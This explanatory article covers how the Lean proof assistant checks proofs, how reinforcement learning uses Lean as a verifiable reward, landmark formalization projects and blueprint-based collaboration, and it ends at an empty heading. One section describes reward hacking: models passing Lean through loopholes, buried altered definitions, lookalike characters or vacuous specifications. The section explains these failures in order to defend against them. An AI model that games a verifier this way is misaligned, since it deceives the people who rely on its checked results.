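# Formal mathematics in proof assistants: what a perfect verifier does and what it leaves to people

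## What does a proof assistant check?

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs by machine. The result is a formal proof, a term Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, uses for a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do the checking by hand, but in practice there are far too many steps. In a journal proof, the author leaves out whatever a trained reader can supply, and a referee decides whether the gaps are harmless.

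Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, now the proof assistant mathematicians use most, at Microsoft in 2013. Most AI systems that write formal proofs also use Lean. These systems can produce proofs much faster than people can read them, and Lean can check the proofs without a human reader. How useful this is depends on exactly what Lean checks, which a very small theorem is enough to show.

### One theorem, from code to acceptance

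The theorem below follows one in Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the system's official tutorial.

```
theorem test (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `A B : Prop` introduces two arbitrary propositions, A and B. The hypothesis `ha : A` assumes that A is true and gives the name `ha` to a proof of A. `hb : B` does the same for B. The next colon separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, in which `∧` means "and". In English, the statement is that if A is true and B is true, then A and B and A are true. This is obviously true, so the reader can concentrate on how the proof assistant works.

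The proof belongs after `:=`, and so far there isn't one. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the declaration but issues a warning, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, explain to mathematicians new to the system. A real proof looks like this:

```
theorem test (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
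  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The five lines after `by` are tactics, commands that tell Lean how to build a proof. As the author types, Lean displays the goal, which is what remains to be proved. At the start, the goal is the whole conclusion, which Lean parses as A ∧ (B ∧ A). The rule `And.intro` turns a proof of X and a proof of Y into a proof of X ∧ Y. Applying it backwards replaces the goal with two smaller ones, A and B ∧ A. The line `exact ha` closes the goal A, because `ha` is a proof of A. The second `apply And.intro` splits B ∧ A into B and A, and the last two lines close those, leaving no goals.

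The tactics are not themselves the proof. They are instructions for building one, and what they build is a proof term, a single expression that Lean can print on request:

```
fun A B ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

The angle brackets are shorthand for `And.intro`. An author could have written different tactics, or fewer, and arrived at the same term.

That expression counts as a proof because of its type. Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 1, for instance, can have the type of natural numbers. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, another chapter of the tutorial, explains that a statement is itself a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, a program therefore only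 has to work out the expression's type and compare it with the statement.

The kernel, the small core of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, does this. For `test`, it starts from the hypotheses `ha`, which has type A, and `hb`, which has type B. The inner pair therefore has type B ∧ A, and the whole pair has type A ∧ (B ∧ A). That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem, and later proofs may cite it. If a faulty tactic had produced `⟨hb, ⟨ha, hb⟩⟩` instead, the kernel would have computed the type B ∧ (A ∧ B), found no match and rejected the term. In longer proofs the two types may look different, and the kernel then unfolds definitions and does calculations to see whether they agree.

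The elaborator, a much larger piece of software than the kernel, processes the author's code before the kernel checks it. It runs the tactics and fills in the details that authors leave out, as Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. Users can extend it with their own tactics, which may search, guess or call an AI model. A bug in a tactic can waste a user's time, but it cannot by itself make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still has to check the tactic's output. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. Three older proof assistants, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light, also confine trust to a small core, and the Rocq manual justifies this separation in the same terms. The design also makes the author's identity irrelevant, because the kernel checks a proof term the same way whether it came from a professor or a language model.

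### Definitions, axioms and the library

The statement of `test` uses only "and". Most mathematical statements use definitions, which give a name to an object or a property. This one defines even numbers:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
```

The definition makes `IsEven n` mean that n is twice some natural number k. The kernel treats definitions and theorems alike, as named expressions with types, but for people they differ a good deal. Once a theorem has a proof, hardly anyone needs to know which proof it was, whereas every statement about `IsEven` takes its meaning from the definition. If the author had typed 3 instead of 2, the kernel would have checked theorems about `IsEven` just as strictly, but they would have been theorems about multiples of three.

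Proofs also have to start somewhere. An axiom in Lean is a statement that counts as proved without a proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three, which Lean's *Axioms and Computation* sets out:

- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) permits a proof to treat two statements as equal, and so to swap one for the other anywhere, when each implies the other.
- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) permits a proof to treat related objects as one and the same, as when arithmetic modulo 7 identifies 4 with 11.
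- Choice (`Classical.choice`) permits a proof to take an object of some kind from the bare fact that one exists, with no recipe for finding it.

These axioms imply the law of excluded middle, the law that for every statement, either it or its negation is true. The theorem `test` does not depend on any of them.

Anyone can declare further axioms, but Lean cannot check that they are consistent. *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted, 2025), an introduction for programmers, declares the axiom 2 = 3 and proves 2 + 2 = 6. One tactic uses the axiom to rewrite the goal as 3 + 3 = 6, and another confirms this by calculation. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the conclusion follows from the axiom.

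`sorry` works in the same way. It uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which, according to Lean's *Axioms*, can prove anything. Lean's editor marks a theorem as successful if its own proof is complete, even if it cites a lemma that ends in `sorry`. Careful users therefore run the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. In July 2025, overreacted showed the result of running it on Fermat's Last Theorem in a formalization that was then far from finished. The file contained what looked like a proof, but the list included `sorryAx`, which a finished proof must not depend on.

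`And.intro` comes with Lean. Proofs of serious theorems cite much more, mostly from Mathlib, a community-built library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017. Hales puts its present size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cites it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. An AI system also starts every proof with these results, and with the choices people made in designing and reviewing the library.

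### Cheap to check, hard to find

Lean's tutorial distinguishes two ways a computer can help establish a theorem, by finding a proof or by verifying an existing one. These take very different amounts of work. To verify the term for `test`, the kernel checks it part by part. The work grows roughly with the term's length, except where a short step requires a long calculation. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original but can still recheck all of Mathlib.

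Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. If 30 tactics look plausible at each point, a proof of 20 tactics is one of 30²⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 × 10²⁹, while checking the right sequence takes 20 steps. Good judgment about which tactics to try greatly reduces the number of sequences to search, but it doesn't guarantee that a proof will be found. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. It follows that no computable formula can bound in advance the length of a statement's shortest proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state in Lean, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it, and the proof fills over 100 pages.

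This imbalance suits machine learning very well. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The difficulty is usually where to get the scores. For essays or advice, developers often train a second model to imitate human ratings, and that model can be wrong in ways that the first one learns to exploit. For formal proofs, Lean supplies the score: 1 if it accepts the proof, 0 if it does not. A training signal that comes from an automatic check like this is a verifiable reward. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, with the signs turned round, training tries to maximize

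$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{verify}(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here y is a proof that the model π_θ writes for a statement from the training set, and verify(y) is its score. The remaining term penalizes drift from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) follows this scheme. For each statement, the model writes a group of complete proofs, Lean compiles them all, and the training program compares each proof's reward with the rewards of the rest of the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure has a weight of about −0.6, so training makes proofs like the two successes more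 likely. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that statement. A model that never succeeds therefore cannot learn from Lean's checks alone and needs some other way to reach its first correct proofs.

More detailed feedback helps somewhat. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) splits each attempted proof into its tactics and uses Lean to identify the sound steps and the first one that failed. On benchmarks such as MiniF2F and ProofNet, models trained on this feedback did better in most settings than models trained only on whether the whole proof passed. Neither method needs a human grader, so only computing power limits the amount of feedback. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems, trained without human graders on a very large scale, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits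 much of its success to learning from experience it generated itself.

### What "perfect" would require

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves open one way for such training to go wrong, which is that the model may find answers that pass the check without being correct. A perfect verifier would accept only valid proofs, be impossible to deceive, and test what people care about. Lean can seem to be such a verifier, which would rule out this failure and make mathematics the only thing people want from AI that has one.

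The kernel checks proof terms to make sure that proofs are valid, and it does nothing else. It is small enough that outsiders have written their own versions to compare with it. But people wrote the kernel, so it could still have bugs.

Deception is harder to exclude, because a Lean file is a program as well as a proof. It can introduce new notation, and its tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the computer that runs them. In Lean's reference manual, an "honest" proof attempt may contain mistakes, while a "malicious" one exploits bugs or misleads its reader. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is sensible because a model rewarded only for getting a file past Lean earns as much for exploiting a loophole as for a real proof. For such cases the manual recommends comparator, a tool that confirms that a proof establishes exactly a given trusted statement, using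 only permitted axioms. This check would be needed even if the kernel were flawless, since the person reading the result can be fooled even when the logic is sound. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, gives two examples: an altered definition buried so deep that no referee will look at it, and a character replaced by a lookalike.

The kernel helps least with whether a proof establishes what people care about, so somebody has to read the statement and judge it. Liehr and colleagues stress that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its reader thinks. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every natural number less than zero is prime, because there are no such numbers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns of the same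 problem in software verification, where a model can earn its reward by writing a specification so weak or empty that almost anything satisfies it.

Even a valid proof of the right statement may leave a mathematician dissatisfied. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 articles of new mathematical results, many of them accompanied by Lean code. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, responded in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief little more than an appeal to authority until one has studied the argument and been convinced by it.

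## How much human work did machine-checked proofs take before AI?

Before AI systems could help, people wrote formal proofs themselves. Three large projects formalized the four color theorem (finished in 2005), the odd order theorem (2012) and the Kepler conjecture (2014). Formalizing the Kepler conjecture alone took about 20 person-years.

The four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture were already famous for their computer-assisted proofs, which are easy to confuse with formal proofs. In a computer-assisted proof, a program does a calculation that is too long to do by hand, and readers have to trust that the programmers made no mistakes. In a formal proof, a proof assistant checks the whole argument, including any such calculation. The first proof of the four color theorem was computer-assisted but had not been checked by a proof assistant, while the formal proof of the odd order theorem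 involves no long calculation.

### The four color theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was coloring a map of England's counties and noticed that four colors were enough to give neighboring counties different colors. He asked whether this held for every map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved in 1976 that it does. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, this was the first major theorem proved using a computer.

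They start by supposing that some maps need five colors, and consider one with as few regions as possible. This map cannot contain a region with only three neighbors. If it did, one could erase a border of that region to get a smaller map, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the border back. The three neighbors use at most three colors, so a fourth is free for the region. Arrangements like this, which a smallest counterexample cannot contain, are called "reducible".

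If exactly three borders meet at every corner, a map with F regions has an average of 6 − 12/F sides per region, so some region has five sides or fewer. Alfred Kempe argued in 1879 that all these cases are reducible, which would have proved the theorem. Eleven years later Percy Heawood pointed out that the argument fails for regions with five sides. Appel and Haken replaced the five-sided region with 1,476 larger configurations. They argued, mostly by hand, that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that each one is reducible.

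Many mathematicians were unhappy with the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faced, including 400 microfiche pages and results from about 1,200 hours of computer time. The most thorough check Thomas knew of was a master's thesis, which covered about 40 percent of one part in a year. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, thought the use of a computer might be a necessary evil, and were more disturbed that nobody had fully checked the part that people were supposed to check by hand.

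In 1993, Robertson, Thomas and two colleagues tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and soon gave up. They spent a year making their own, which uses the same approach with 633 configurations. It needs 32 rules to show that one of these configurations must appear, where Appel and Haken needed 487. The group wrote out this part of the argument so that a person could check it in a few months or a computer in a few minutes. Proving that the configurations are reducible still required a computer.

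Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, turned this simpler proof into a formal one. He says in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that he came across it while looking for a programming exercise for students, and that he first wanted only to test how fast Coq (now Rocq) could calculate. He writes in *Formal Proof* that he proved part of the code correct, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. The only way to be sure was to formalize the whole theorem.

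The calculations turned out to be the easy part, and Gonthier finished them in a few months of part-time work. For the largest configurations, showing reducibility means checking about 20 million cases, far too many to write out as separate logical steps. Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests a configuration, and proved once that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Each configuration then needed only a short proof that applies this theorem and has Coq run the program.

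The graph theory took a few years. Mathematicians who reason about maps rely on pictures to see which region lies inside a ring of others, or which comes next in clockwise order. In Coq, Gonthier had to supply that information explicitly, so he described maps as hypermaps, a structure that other mathematicians had introduced earlier. A hypermap has one point, or dart, for each corner of each region, and three functions that move from dart to dart around an edge, a node (a point where borders meet) or a face. Applying all three in turn leads back to the starting dart. A hypermap is planar, meaning that it can lie flat without crossings, if

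$$E + N + F = D + 2C$$

where E, N and F count the edges, nodes and faces, D counts the darts, and C counts the separate pieces. A cube has 12 edges, 8 nodes, 6 faces and 24 darts, all in one piece, so both sides equal 26.

Gonthier also had to invent a version of the Jordan curve theorem for hypermaps. The original theorem is that a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The new version gave him a definition of planarity that, as far as he knew, nobody had used before.

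He first proved the theorem for hypermaps, but a skeptical reader would have had to work through 5,000 lines of combinatorics to confirm that this was the four color theorem. So he also proved it for ordinary regions of the plane, where the statement rests on about 140 lines of basic definitions. The other 60,000 or so lines need no human review.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. According to Hales (2024) in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, twelve referees worked on it for years until they became exhausted and quit. They were strongly convinced that the approach was right, but they could not check every step. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete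 certification.

Frustrated by the delay, Hales announced a project in January 2003 to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". Its official account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), has 22 authors, who worked in Munich, Hanoi, Pittsburgh and elsewhere, mostly with the proof assistant HOL Light.

They chose a formal statement that is as simple as possible. For every packing of balls of radius 1, with V as the set of their centers, there is a constant c such that for every r ≥ 1,

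$$|V \cap B(0,r)| \;\le\; \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

The left side counts the centers inside a sphere of radius r. Dividing the inequality by r³ gives a bound on density, π/√18 + c/r, whose second term approaches zero as the sphere grows. The statement doesn't use volume or limits, so a reader has fewer definitions to check.

The proof has four parts, so people could divide the work. One part is the text, about 300 pages of ordinary mathematical argument. It reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to a single ball and its close neighbors, and describes each possible counterexample by a graph. Major work on formalizing the text began in 2008, and a conference in Hanoi the following year brought in many more people. They followed a book by Hales that gave a detailed plan, or blueprint, for the formal proof.

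The other three parts are computer calculations. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow, in Munich, formalized the search that lists every graph a counterexample could have. The final version lists 18,762 graphs, which the search finds by going through about two billion. They used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, which can translate a formula into program code and run it quickly.

Linear programs then rule out the graphs on the list. A linear program has only linear constraints, so each nonlinear term is replaced with a new variable. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with the constraints x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible because x + y is at least 6. The proof has 43,078 linear programs. Ordinary software found suitable multipliers for the constraints, and HOL Light only had to multiply, add and confirm the contradiction. Steven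 Obua began this part in his doctoral thesis, and Alexey Solovyev completed it.

Solovyev also formalized the most demanding calculations, nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables. He used interval arithmetic, which works with ranges instead of single numbers. A simple example is showing that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2. Calculating the range of each term separately only places the result between −0.11 and 1.22. Using derivatives as well narrows the range to between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the claim. HOL Light has to prove every multiplication in such a calculation as a small theorem, so the inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

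The team finished in 2014. Hales estimates that the project took 20 years of work, and it required about half a million lines of proof scripts, the code that people write to build formal proofs. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant error in the hardest part of the original text. They acknowledge that they changed the proof too much to say whether the 1998 version was free of errors. Flyspeck therefore established that the Kepler conjecture is true, but the referees' original task of checking the 1998 proof was never completed.

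### The odd order theorem

A group is a collection of reversible operations that can follow one another, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. Finite groups break down into simple groups somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes, and a finite group is "solvable" if all of its pieces are cycles of prime length. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson gave a 255-page proof that every finite group with an odd number of operations is solvable.

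Gonthier next proposed to formalize the Feit-Thompson odd order theorem. He told Knies in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* that his team first thought he had delusions of grandeur. He had formalized the four color theorem largely on his own, but this time he led a group, and the resulting paper has 15 authors. They finished on September 20, 2012, after more than six years, with about 170,000 lines of Coq.

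Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues write in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that the work was hard because the proof combines so many different theories. It treats the same object as a group at one point and as a vector space at another. Readers make the switch without noticing, but in Coq each switch needs explicit support. The team therefore spent much of its effort deciding how to represent mathematical objects. For example, they treated most groups as parts of one larger group with a shared operation, which saved a great deal of translation between them. This loses no generality, because any two groups fit inside a larger one.

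Gonthier told Knies that the real purpose of proving the theorem was to learn how to build these theories and make them fit together. The project produced reusable libraries of group theory, linear algebra and Galois theory, which Gonthier (2017) credits with making the final formal proof comparable in size to the 250-page textbook version. Flyspeck's members, by contrast, mostly proved lemmas in the narrow form they needed, apart from John Harrison's general libraries for HOL Light.

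The odd order scripts were still useful in July 2026, when AI agents wrote the first Lean proof of the theorem. The agents worked from the textbooks, but Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026) notes that they consulted the comments in the Coq version for steps that the textbooks leave out.

### Where the years went

| Theorem | People | Time | Lines | What readers still had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
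| Four color | Gonthier, with help from Benjamin Werner | 2000–2005, partly part-time | about 60,000 | Coq, and the software and hardware that run it; about 140 lines of definitions |
| Odd order | 15 authors | six years, to 2012 | about 170,000 | Coq, with no added axioms; the definitions in the statement |
| Kepler | 22 authors | 2003–2014, about 20 person-years | about 500,000 | HOL Light and Isabelle; a statement translated by hand from one to the other; a modified HOL Light that combined the inequalities |

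The table does not reliably show which project took the most labor. Fifteen people over six years could have put in anything up to 90 person-years, and a line of Coq is not equivalent to a line of HOL Light. The table also leaves out work other mathematicians had already done. Gonthier started from the simplified proof by Robertson and colleagues, and the odd order team started from two books in which group theorists had streamlined Feit and Thompson's argument, but Hales had no such simplified proof to work from.

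Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that only "massive rote coding work" separates an accepted proof from a formal one. Formalization did involve plenty of rote work. Hales recorded about 10,000 of his own searches for the names of theorems he wanted to cite. He and his colleagues put codes such as OUIJTWY in both the book and the scripts so that they could match the lemmas after each revision. They also had to deal with three slightly different libraries for lists. Gonthier spent several months of part-time work fitting the pieces of his proof together.

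But most of the years went into working on the mathematics rather than formalizing it. Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy the original proof faithfully, and revisionists, who try to improve it, and he counts himself a revisionist. Each week he asked himself whether to revise the mathematics or formalize what he had, and until shortly before the end he always chose to revise. At one point the text was approaching 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up the space around the balls, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. Gonthier's years on hypermaps were also mostly mathematical work.

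Solovyev's work on the inequalities was more like engineering. He built large addition and multiplication tables inside HOL Light and found the lowest precision at which each calculation would still work. Without these savings, the calculation would have taken too long even on a large cloud computer.

### Was it still so expensive in 2025?

Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, thinks formalization has a worse reputation than it deserves, and he cites two earlier estimates. In 2008 Hales gave the standard figure as one week of labor per page of textbook mathematics. In 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison thought an expert in ideal circumstances could formalize half a page to a page in a long day. At Hales's rate, a 300-page text would take nearly six years of work. Flyspeck's 20 years also covered the calculations and the redesign of the proof.

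Bernstein, starting as a beginner, wrote computer-checked proofs for four of his papers in a few weeks each. The rest of the work on the four papers took about a year in total. One of the proofs has 9,951 lines, which would have taken about five months at Flyspeck's average of 25,000 lines per person-year. He warns, though, that line counts are terrible predictors of time and frighten off mathematicians who would have time to write such proofs. He suggests that authors might have time to write them for half of the proofs they publish.

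Four papers by one author are weak evidence for that. Bernstein was also formalizing his own theorems, so he already understood the proofs, whereas most of the people on Flyspeck and the odd order project had to learn someone else's. Most of the background he needed was already in the libraries. The libraries lacked the background for two other papers, and he left their theorems unchecked. He estimates that adding it would take a few months for each paper.

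## How do people plan a large formalization?

When twenty people formalize someone else's proof, most of them won't know it as well as Bernstein knew his own. Large Lean projects therefore start from a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language that splits the proof into small statements and records how they depend on each other. Hales's book served this purpose for Flyspeck. Many Lean projects now use leanblueprint, a program by the mathematician Patrick Massot that turns the plan into a web page with a dependency diagram. *DAPS* (2026), which uses these diagrams to help AI provers find relevant lemmas, collects 53 open blueprint projects with 3,805 entries in all. Fourteen of the projects were complete, and the least advanced was 29 percent formalized.

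### From a proof to a list of tasks

An expert begins by rewriting the paper proof as a series of small definitions and lemmas, each lemma with a short proof. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the fact that a + b = b + a for natural numbers. In the version below, S(a) is the number after a.

| Node | Content | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of addition | a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b) | nothing to prove |
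| Zero lemma | 0 + b = b | the definition |
| Successor lemma | S(a) + b = S(a + b) | the definition |
| Theorem | a + b = b + a | the definition and both lemmas |

Each row is a node in the dependency graph, and the last column gives the links between nodes. The blueprint also explains each proof. For the theorem, it would describe an induction on a. If a is 0, both sides equal b, by the zero lemma and the definition. If the theorem holds for a, then S(a) + b = S(a + b) = S(b + a) = b + S(a). The first step uses the successor lemma, and the last uses the definition.

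Nobody can state the lemmas in Lean until someone has defined addition. A Lean expert then types in all three statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and three people can take one proof each. Whoever proves the theorem can cite the successor lemma before anyone has proved it, because Lean only needs its statement. Colors on the graph show volunteers which nodes are finished and which they could start on.

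Lean checks that the lemmas and the theorem fit together. Suppose the planner dropped an S and wrote the successor lemma as S(a) + b = a + b. The person working on the theorem would get as far as b + a, where the proof needs S(b + a), and Lean would reject the step. The person working on the lemma would be unable to prove it, because it is false. Once all the proofs are finished, `#print axioms` confirms that no `sorry` remains.

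As a result, contributors can work on a node while knowing only its immediate surroundings. In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) point out that after Lean checks a proof, the rest of the project can use the statement but nothing inside the proof. Contributors can therefore replace a clumsy proof without breaking anything elsewhere. If someone changes a statement, Lean flags every proof that no longer works.

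The graph is less reliable, because in Massot's system people enter the links and mark finished nodes by hand. Zhu and colleagues wrote a tool that reads this information from the Lean code instead. When they converted existing projects, they found lemmas that nothing used and links that people had forgotten. These mistakes cannot make a false theorem pass, but volunteers can end up working on the wrong task because of them. An accurate graph can also help people spot a bad statement. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noticed that the AI-generated proof of one lemma used none of the lemmas around it, and the lemma turned out to be misstated.

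### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The project that made blueprints well known began with a proof that its author did not fully trust. Peter Scholze, at the University of Bonn, and Dustin Clausen want to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for questions about continuity, with what they call condensed sets. Their proposal has to work for real functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces such as spaces of functions, and that depends on one difficult theorem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze proved it in his head during one week in July 2019. He finished on a Friday, afraid that he could not rebuild the argument if he stopped for the weekend.

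On December 5, 2020, Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a theorem from his work on condensed mathematics. His *Liquid tensor experiment* gives his reasons. He thought it might be his most important theorem so far, and being 99.9 percent sure of it was not enough. Other mathematicians would cite the result without reading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this proof. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong, because top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture, and that proof later turned out to have a fatal error.

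Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the work. He had worried that he might spend two years on it and other mathematicians would not care, since Scholze had already proved the theorem, so he had asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the project's importance. One half of the project was to prove Theorem 9.4 from Scholze's lecture notes, a technical statement containing the part of the argument that Scholze trusted least. The other half was to prove that Theorem 9.4 implies the main theorem. The team wrote a blueprint for Theorem 9.4, and *lean liquid* notes that mathematicians with no Lean training could follow it.

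Commelin posted pieces of the proof on Zulip, the Lean community's discussion board, and people took the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student in Cambridge, saw a request for Gordan's lemma, which was close to his own field, and spent a week on it. Scholze answered questions on Zulip throughout. Commelin finished this half at 1:10 a.m. on May 29, 2021.

The other half needed a lot of algebra that Lean's library did not yet have. The team planned it by writing `sorry` for definitions as well as proofs. For example, they declared early on that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, a setting in which many standard algebraic tools work. The whole team could then use those tools immediately, while some members split the declaration into smaller claims and proved them.

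They also changed the proof. Scholze had used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. In a progress report, the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, the team explains that the argument needs only two of their properties. A simpler object, MacLane's Q′ construction, has both, and the team could build it directly in Lean. To use it they needed a new lemma. The theorem is about Ext groups, which measure, roughly, the ways to build a larger object out of two given ones, and the lemma is that

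$$\text{if } \mathrm{Ext}^i(Q'(A),B)=0 \text{ for all } i\ge 0, \text{ then } \mathrm{Ext}^i(A,B)=0 \text{ for all } i\ge 0.$$

As far as they knew, this had never appeared in print.

They completed the project on July 14, 2022. The draft announcement in Commelin's *blogpost* (2022) lists 18 people who took part in the formalization. Two days later, the code was about 91,000 lines long.

The main theorem was correct, as Scholze had expected, but he learned something about why. Gordan's lemma had required a lot of convex geometry, and in June 2021 he wrote that this made him see that the proof works by turning a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers. Commelin and Topaz quote his remark that, while looking for the proof, he could not keep all its objects in his "RAM". Lean had helped him follow the proof. He told Quanta Magazine that he now thought anything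 could in principle be formalized in Lean.

### Three weeks for a new theorem

A year later, a much shorter project showed how fast this way of working could be. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture is about sets of n-bit strings, which are added bit by bit without carrying. Let A be such a set, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then A should resemble a subgroup, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved that A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than A.

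Tao and Yaël Dillies then set up a project to formalize the proof. Tao broke it into short lemmas, and volunteers claimed them on Zulip. *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023) acknowledges the many participants, who finished in three weeks, before the paper had gone to a journal.

The project moved this quickly in large part because of the theorem. Tao (2023) commented during the project that the proof was short and elementary enough for him to write most of the blueprint in advance, largely by adapting the paper. He thought a bigger project would need a group of people to develop the blueprint while others were already writing Lean. He considered the blueprint as important as the code.

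The formal proof also made the theorem easier to improve. Jyun-Jie Liao found that changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8 lowers the exponent from 12 to 11. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, uses this example to explain that when someone changes the number in a formal proof, Lean shows which steps fail. The volunteers formalized the improvement in a second stage, which *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* lists as complete.

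Both of these projects are mostly algebra and combinatorics, which suit proof assistants. Massot wanted to show that geometry could be formalized too, and chose sphere eversion, the theorem that a sphere can turn inside out by passing through itself without forming a crease. Massot, van Doorn and Nash (2022), in *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion*, derived it from a much more general theorem of Mikhail Gromov. They carried out Gromov's argument using a method that Mélanie Theillière had recently published, because it was by far the most efficient of several. They intended about two thirds of their code for Mathlib.

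### The Fermat project at Imperial College

In 2024, Kevin Buzzard began a larger project at Imperial College London to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His five-year grant of £1 million from the EPSRC, a British public research funder, runs until September 2029.

Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem does not closely follow the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, after Richard Taylor had helped him repair a gap. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the project's route almost entirely to Taylor, who planned it in discussions with Buzzard. Taylor knew which later refinements would simplify the argument, and Buzzard knew what would be easy or hard in Lean. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* describes the resulting proof as a 21st-century one.

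Even with this route, a complete proof was too much to promise, so Buzzard told his funders only that he would reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In a dependency graph, this means proving the nodes above a certain line and assuming those below it. This reduction still includes the work that made Wiles famous, and it gives the project a definite end point. The blueprint for this initial phase alone is 86 pages long, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose Claude model formalized a complete proof in 2026 by an older route.

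In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard describes how he also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where other people can use them, and to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof interactively. A checked proof would not provide either of these. Both are reasons to prefer the modern route, since definitions that only the 1995 argument needs would be less useful to number theorists now.

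### Where a plan needs experts

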